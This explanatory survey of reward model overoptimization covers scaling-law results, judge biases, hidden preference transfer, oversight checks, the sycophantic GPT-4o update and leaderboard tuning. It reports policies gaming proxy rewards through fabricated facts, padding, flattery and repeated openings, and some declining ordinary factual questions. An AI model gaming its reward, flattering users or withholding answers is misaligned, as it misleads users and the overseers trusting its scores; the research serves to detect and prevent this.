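*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used this design with GPT-3 models. The gold reward model had 6 billion parameters, and most of the proxies were far smaller, down to 3 million. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers to written instructions, and the answer it scored higher was always marked as preferred. The researchers then optimised against each proxy both by training a policy with PPO and by sampling *n* answers from the untrained policy and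 keeping the one with the highest proxy score.

They measured how far each method had moved from the starting policy by *d*, the square root of the KL divergence. The gain in gold reward followed a different formula for each method:

$$R_{\text{best of } n} = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here α describes the early improvement and β how quickly it fades. The best-of-*n* gain peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. The gain from reinforcement learning peaks at *d* = e^(α/β − 1) and reaches zero at about 2.7 times that distance, if the formula holds that far. The proxy reward keeps rising long after these peaks.

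Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using values of *n* up to 1,000, then confirmed it with *n* up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the gold reward peaked later and higher. A larger policy gained less from training but peaked at almost the same distance from its starting point. Adding a KL penalty, like stopping early, kept the policy closer to that point but did not raise the gold reward at any given distance, although the researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings.

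*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods such as DPO, which have no separate reward model. The paper used GPT-4's verdicts to measure quality. Correcting for answer length did not prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

### A plateau instead of a fall

More recent models don't always show the fall. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, trained policies and Bradley-Terry proxies with 1 to 2 billion parameters. Their gold reward was the average of two reward models with 8 billion parameters each. They put the proxy and gold rewards on a common scale and calculated the share of the proxy's gain that the gold reward did not confirm:

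$$1 - \frac{\Delta_{\text{gold}}}{\Delta_{\text{proxy}}}$$

After 600 updates this share was between 41% and 66%, depending on the policy and proxy. In one run it rose from 7% at step 50 to 39% by the end. The gold reward stopped improving partway through, then fell by at most 0.10 standard deviations from its peak.

Wang and colleagues attribute the plateau to their KL penalty, which limits how far the policy can move. Gao and colleagues ran most of their experiments without one. The two results are compatible if the penalty halts training near the top of the curve. A plateau still wastes computation, and a developer who watches only the proxy would think the policy was improving.

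### Too few comparisons

A proxy can be wrong because chance affected the verdicts it learned from. Suppose that true utilities and errors are independent and normally distributed. If an answer's fitted utility is above average by some amount, its true utility is above average by only a fraction of that amount, which Gao and colleagues give as

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{true utility})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{true utility}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{error})}$$

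Suppose the true utilities in a group of eight answers have a standard deviation of 0.5. With one verdict per pair and no penalty, each fitted utility has an error variance of about 0.5, so on average only a third of an answer's apparent lead is real. Four independent verdicts per pair would raise that to two thirds. These errors reduce the gain from optimisation, but they can't explain a fall in true utility, because answers with higher fitted utilities are still better on average.

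Fresh comparisons reduce this problem considerably. A reward model trained once keeps its chance errors, and the policy can learn to exploit them. When developers fit a new scale to each group, the chance errors differ each time and partly cancel over many updates, though they still make each update less accurate.

In experiments with fixed data, reward models trained on more comparisons were more reliable. Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. When Wang and colleagues used proxies to pick the best of 64 answers, the unconfirmed share of the gain fell from 42% with 5,000 comparisons to 25% with 20,000 and 17% with 80,000.

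Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit on what *M* comparisons can achieve. They assume that the true rewards of possible answers are independent normal draws with standard deviation σ. The comparisons involve at most 2*M* answers and reveal nothing about any others, so the policy can do no better than choose the best of those 2*M*. If a fraction *p* of answers is relevant to any given prompt and the KL divergence is at most *K*, the average gain is at most

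$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

This limit grows very slowly with the number of comparisons. With *p* = 1 and no constraint on KL, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit by only 37%. The formula also suggests how far to optimise, since letting *K* grow much beyond log(*pM*) adds risk without raising the limit.

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters, using proxies to choose among up to 8,192 answers. The best gold reward grew roughly with the square root of log *M*, even when random Bradley-Terry labels reversed about a third of the verdicts. For the smallest proxy, growth with log *M* fitted almost as well. The larger data sets also covered more prompts, from 2 up to 1,000, so the improvement may come as much from the variety of prompts as from the number of verdicts. They did not train a policy, and their theory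 doesn't cover comparisons chosen in response to the policy's current outputs.

### Answers unlike those compared

Training also changes the policy's answers. If longer answers were usually better in the original comparisons, a reward model may learn that length is good and keep rewarding it in answers far longer than any in its training data. Gao and colleagues expect this problem to explain most of β, and therefore most of the eventual fall in gold reward. This is their interpretation of the curves, since they did not vary this cause separately.

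The usual remedy is to refit the reward model to comparisons of the policy's latest answers. Suppose developers do this *k* times at equal distances, and that α and β stay the same. Gao and colleagues calculate that the final gold reward rises by

$$\beta d \log k$$

The α term doesn't change, so refitting would help with unfamiliar answers but not with the errors that α reflects. The formula must fail when *k* is very large, because it would then predict unlimited gains. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi tested repeated refitting in 2025 and, according to Wang and colleagues, found that it reduced over-optimisation but helped less with each round.

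Fitting a scale to every group is the most extreme form of this remedy. However, the judge is usually a trained model too, and the policy's answers may become unlike anything the judge was trained on.

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) report the closest test in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*. They trained a gold judge with 32 billion parameters to predict which of two Reddit stories had received more votes, then used its verdicts on human-written stories to train smaller judges. At each update, the policy wrote two new stories for each prompt, a small judge that stayed fixed throughout compared them in both orders, and DPO trained the policy on the result.

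The policies' ratings from the gold judge still fell after a peak. In one run with a policy and a judge of 4 billion parameters each, the policy's Elo rating dropped from 803 to 501. On the usual Elo scale, the gold judge would prefer the earlier version about 85% of the time. Ratings fell by an average of 130 points with judges that reasoned in writing before answering, compared with 60 for judges that answered immediately. Part of these average falls must be due to chance, because the highest of nearly 50 noisy ratings in a run will usually be too high.

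A judge's accuracy on human-written stories also poorly predicted its value in training. The reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often, but the judges that answered immediately produced the policy with the higher peak in seven of eight matched settings. The two kinds of judge differed in training method as well as in reasoning. The gold judge also answered immediately, so it may have shared preferences with the immediate-answer judges. When a different large model compared stories from the best policies, it preferred those from the immediate-answer judges in 42 of 80 cases, which is too close to even to show which kind of judge produced better policies.

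### A judge with a consistent bias

Collecting more or newer comparisons can't correct a bias that the judge applies every time. Suppose that adding a hundred words to a poem lowers its utility by 0.2, but the judge's liking for length adds 0.5 to the longer version's log-odds of winning. The longer version then wins about 57% of the time. Unlike chance errors, this bias pushes the policy in the same direction at every update.

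The bias can also be invisible within a group. Once all the poems are equally padded, none gains an advantage from padding, and the average win rate is still one half. Similarly, a judge that reads two stories for one prompt can't notice repetition across prompts. In one of the story-writing runs, 94% of the stories from the highest-rated version of the policy began with the same line.

Wang and colleagues show how closely a policy can follow such preferences. They used two proxies, one based on the language model Qwen and the other on Llama, which were trained on comparisons labelled using the same gold reward and were equally accurate on held-out comparisons. They trained policies against each proxy, then asked them about studies, laws and towns that don't exist. Policies trained against the Qwen proxy, which favoured confident detail, invented information 97% to 100% of the time. Those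 trained against the Llama proxy did so only 17% to 30% of the time, but they also left most ordinary factual questions unanswered, typically explaining how to look up the answer instead.

Neither proxy penalised answers that repeated a user's mistaken suggestion, although the gold reward rated those answers much lower. Such answers did not become more common during training. Training may therefore leave a fault in place when the proxy doesn't penalise it, but makes the fault more common when the proxy rewards it.

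In this experiment the bias was in the proxies, so fresh verdicts from the gold reward could have corrected it wherever the two disagreed. If the judge supplying the verdicts has the bias, the comparisons can't correct it. Even a gold judge can be vulnerable. In preliminary work for *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), policies trained on language-model judges tended to write text aimed at high scores, and the researchers added a rule and other safeguards to the judging prompt.

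### A hidden preference that passes through scores

A judge's preference can influence a policy even when the texts the judge scores seem unrelated to that preference. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026), small language models wrote lists of invented words or decimal numbers. The judge was a copy of the same model, instructed or further trained to have a favourite animal. It scored each list by how likely it was to write that list itself. The researchers then trained the policy on these scores with GRPO, which standardised them within groups of eight.

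The researchers trained pairs of policies from the same weights and prompts, but with different judges. One judge might prefer elephants and the other tigers. After 80 updates, the researchers measured how much more likely each policy was to name one animal than the other when asked for its favourite.

The experiment covered 48 combinations of policy, judge type, list type and animal pair, but two were excluded because the starting model wrote too few valid lists. The preference passed to the policy in 17 of the remaining 46, after correction for the number of tests. Six of those 17 used lists containing only numbers. The effects were small. The largest changed the relative likelihood of the two animals' names by about 18%, and the animals named in sampled answers rarely changed.

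The size of the first update helps explain how this can happen. If *B* is the policy's preference for elephants over tigers, then approximately

$$\Delta B \approx \eta \sum_i A_i k_i$$

where η is the learning rate, *A*ᵢ is the advantage of list *i*, and *k*ᵢ is how much making that list more likely would also raise *B*. The lists need not mention elephants. It is enough that the judge tends to rank lists with a positive *k* slightly higher. Among the invented words, for instance, judges favoured letters from their own animal's name.

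Two further tests support this explanation. The effect disappeared when the researchers trained both policies in a pair on the average of the two judges' scores. It did not detectably change when they replaced each group's scores with evenly spaced ranks, so the order of the scores was enough to pass on the preference. Win rates or Bradley-Terry utilities that put the lists in the same order should therefore pass it on too. But Kim and Choi did not use pairwise comparisons, and a judge's verdicts might be too noisy to preserve such a slight preference.

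They also made judges favour rude, harsh or persuasive answers. This changed how some policies described themselves but moved their implied choices by at most about one percentage point. In two of the six settings with a clear effect at the end of training, the policy moved away from the judge's preference.

The researchers did not detect the effect in any setting when the judges were built on a different model family. This matters for methods in which a policy judges its own answers. By contrast, Wang and colleagues found that sharing a model family did not make a proxy easier to exploit. Such proxies scored their own family's answers about 0.1 standard deviations higher, but GRPO cancels out a bonus that is the same for every answer in a group.

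### Using disagreement and outside checks

If judges have different biases, their disagreements may show which rewards to distrust. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) had two language models rate each answer against a list of medical criteria. They replaced an answer's reward with the average reward of the other answers in its group when the two ratings differed by more than 30% of the scale. This made the answer's advantage zero, so it had no direct effect on the update.

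With Gemini and DeepSeek models as judges, this removed about 5% of answers and raised the policy's score on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, from 0.307 to 0.347. Training on DeepSeek's ratings alone gave 0.338. The best version, which used a different pair of judges and gave more weight to confident ratings, reached 0.364.

The method was sensitive to its settings. On a smaller test set, a threshold of 30% gave a score of 0.330, but 25% gave 0.301 and 35% gave 0.273, both below the 0.314 obtained without discarding anything. With the second pair of judges, discarding answers but not using the confidence weights gave 0.295, worse than training on either judge alone. The HealthBench intervals don't include variation between training runs. On GPQA Diamond, a science test, the gain over the best single judge was not statistically significant with five policies trained per method.

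Two judges can also agree because they share a bias, and discarding their disagreements does not remove that bias. Liu and colleagues point out that it may even remove cases in which one judge correctly spots a danger that the other misses. They used ratings, so they did not test the equivalent for comparisons, which would be to drop pairs that two judges decide differently.

Wang and colleagues tried other remedies. In some runs, they checked a random sample of the policy's answers during training. A checked answer received its gold reward instead of its proxy reward, minus a fine if the proxy had greatly overrated it. They reduced the fine when checks were more frequent, to keep the expected fine constant. The table shows how often two independent judges preferred the trained policy's answers to the starting policy's.

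| Remedy | Win rate over starting policy |
|---|---|
| None | 66.6% |
| Random checks on 2% of answers, large fines | 67.2% |
| Random checks on 5%, no fines | 68.0% |
| Random checks on 20%, small fines | 71.4% |
| Checks where two proxies disagree most | 73.1% |
| Penalty for length | 60.4% |
| Lower of two proxies' scores | 61.4% |

Frequent checks worked better than rare checks with severe fines, probably in part because a few huge fines dominated the updates. Checks aimed at disagreements covered about 8% of answers, compared with 5% for random checks. They improved the result about as much per check as random checks did, so they did better mostly because they covered more answers.

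Taking the lower of two proxies' scores did worse than no remedy, and answers grew to an average of 728 tokens. The length penalty also backfired. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, however, a length penalty cut answers to less than half their length and slightly raised the benchmark score. The penalty's effect therefore depends on whether the extra length was useful.

Outside checks can correct a consistent bias because they bring in information that the judge lacks, which in these experiments came from the gold reward. For poems or conversation, a developer would need careful human assessments, which can also be biased. Gao and colleagues note that their design leaves out any gap between what labellers choose and what people really want.

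### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

Such a gap can affect how a deployed model behaves. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

On May 2, OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The update had done well in OpenAI's standard tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update.

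A thumbs-up rates a single answer, so the incident is not evidence against Bradley-Terry or pairwise comparison in particular. Comparisons would probably have had the same weakness if the same users had preferred the more agreeable of two answers. The trial of the new version failed to catch the problem because, like the added reward, it relied on users' approval. OpenAI did not publish results from runs with and without the new reward, so its explanation is an informed diagnosis rather than an experimental result.

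### Tuning for a public leaderboard

Companies can also target Bradley-Terry scores. In April 2025, Meta announced a score that put an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick second on Chatbot Arena. Meta had optimised that version for conversation but released a different one, which ranked far lower when the site tested it.

Later that month, Shivalika Singh and colleagues argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that a few large companies had an unfair advantage on the site because they could test many private versions and publish only the best result, and because they received more of the site's data. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private versions that Meta tested before releasing Llama 4. The site's operators disputed some of the findings and said testing before release was open to all developers.

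Choosing the highest-scoring of several versions inflates the reported score even if all the versions are equally good. With 27 such versions and a standard error of 10 points each, the highest score would be about 20 points too high on average. New votes after release would remove this error, because it comes from chance.

New votes would not remove an advantage gained by matching voters' tastes. If voters like long, cheerful answers, a model tuned to write them will keep winning. One remedy is to add known features to the Bradley-Terry model, for example

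$$\log\frac{P(i \text{ beats } j)}{P(j \text{ beats } i)} = u_i - u_j + \gamma(\ell_i - \ell_j)$$

where ℓ is an answer's length and γ is the estimated effect of length on votes. Chatbot Arena introduced a ranking adjusted for length and formatting in 2024. Such an adjustment covers only features that someone has thought to measure. It can also penalise a model whose answers are longer because they contain more useful information.

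### Models that judge their own answers

Some developers have the model itself make the comparisons. Moonshot AI's 2025 report on Kimi K2, an open-weight language model, describes doing this for tasks without checkable answers. The model writes several responses, then acts as a critic and ranks them by comparing them in pairs against written criteria. Moonshot keeps training the critic on tasks whose answers a program can check, hoping that this will also improve its judgement on subjective tasks.

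Some of the criteria are meant to prevent the policy from gaming the critic. One forbids opening with praise for the user or the question, and another forbids explaining why the response is good. The report acknowledges that the criteria may favour confident answers to uncertain questions. This resembles the preference that led policies to invent facts in Wang and colleagues' experiment. The judge and the policy are also the same model here, as in the settings where Kim and Choi detected hidden preferences passing through scores.

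Kimi K2, like Nemotron-Cascade 2, has no comparison run, so its benchmark results can't show how much pairwise self-judging contributed. The rules against praise and self-justification are more informative because they target behaviour the developers thought the critic might otherwise reward.

A laboratory could learn more from a single run by saving versions of the policy throughout training and asking independent people to compare the versions' answers. If people began to prefer earlier versions while the critic still scored later ones higher, that would be direct evidence of over-optimisation. It wouldn't show whether ratings, win counts or another judge would have done better.
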